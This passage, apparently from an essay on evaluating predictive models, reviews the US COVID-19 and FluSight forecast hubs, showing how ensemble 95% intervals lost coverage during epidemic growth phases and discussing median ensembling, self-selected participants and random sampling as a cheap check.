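Unlike AlphaFold's users, who rarely learn the true structure, epidemic forecasters see the outcome within weeks. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts in April 2020 from universities, companies and independent groups. Each week, teams used the same file format to submit 23 quantiles for deaths, from 1% to 99%, and seven for cases, the outer two of which form a 95% interval. The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the results.

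A fixed list of quantiles lets the same code combine and score very different models. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the ensemble with 27 models that had submitted forecasts consistently. A third of those models were no more accurate than a simple baseline. The ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021.

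Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did much worse when trends changed. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made for one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. A hospital relying on these intervals would have expected cases to fall outside them one time in 20, but they did so more than half the time while demand for beds was rising.

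A yearly average could hide most of this. If coverage is 50% in 10 weeks of growth and 96% in the other 42, the average is 87%, which looks like a modest shortfall.

The way the ensemble combined forecasts may have contributed. For most of its history it took the median of the teams' values at each quantile. Suppose five teams give 1,200, 1,300, 1,350, 1,400 and 3,000 cases as their 97.5% quantiles. The ensemble's value is 1,350, so its interval misses an outcome of 2,000 even though one team allowed for it. Averaging the teams' probabilities instead would put the upper end where the fifth team sees a 12.5% chance of more cases, assuming the other four see almost none, because a fifth of 12.5% is 2.5%. If that value were 2,200, the interval would include the outcome. The median does ignore a single team's wild errors, which were common enough early on that the hub switched to it from a plain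 average.

Influenza forecasts had a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals fell at longer forecast horizons, and that the ensemble performed worse when hospital admissions changed quickly. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, compared with 12 of 18 in 2022–23.

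When cases turn upwards across the country, forecast intervals for dozens of states fail together, so millions of forecasts provide only a few independent tests of how well the models handle a turning point. The same failure in three waves is stronger evidence than the number of forecasts. A method that widens the intervals after each miss would do so up to four weeks late.

### Missing comparison groups

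Experiments with people and agents mostly last minutes or hours, which is too short to detect this failure. Researchers found it only by following the same forecasters through more than a year of real outcomes. Similarly, Chakravarty and Porter could show that AlphaFold misses the second shape of some proteins only because experimenters had already determined both shapes.

The hubs' records can't establish whether the intervals improved any decision, or whether health departments would have done as well with last week's count, because nobody randomly assigned some departments to receive intervals and others to receive only a central estimate. Forecasts may also change the outcomes they predict. If a forecast surge persuades people to stay at home and cases then fall below the interval, a useful warning counts as a miss.

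Participants were also self-selected. More than 90 groups sent forecasts to the US hub, but Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models, all from teams that kept submitting. A team that skips difficult weeks looks more accurate than one that forecasts every week, so Lopez and colleagues adjusted for missing forecasts. Protein laboratories choose which targets to attempt and which results to publish, so success rates for different design methods are hard to compare.

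A small random sample would fill some of these gaps cheaply. A laboratory could test 100 designs drawn at random from those its filter rejected. If none bound, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rejected designs would bind. If ten bound, the filter would be discarding designs about as good as those in the pooled data. A plant could randomly choose a few pumps just above its threshold whose failure would be tolerable, leave them uninspected, and record what happens.
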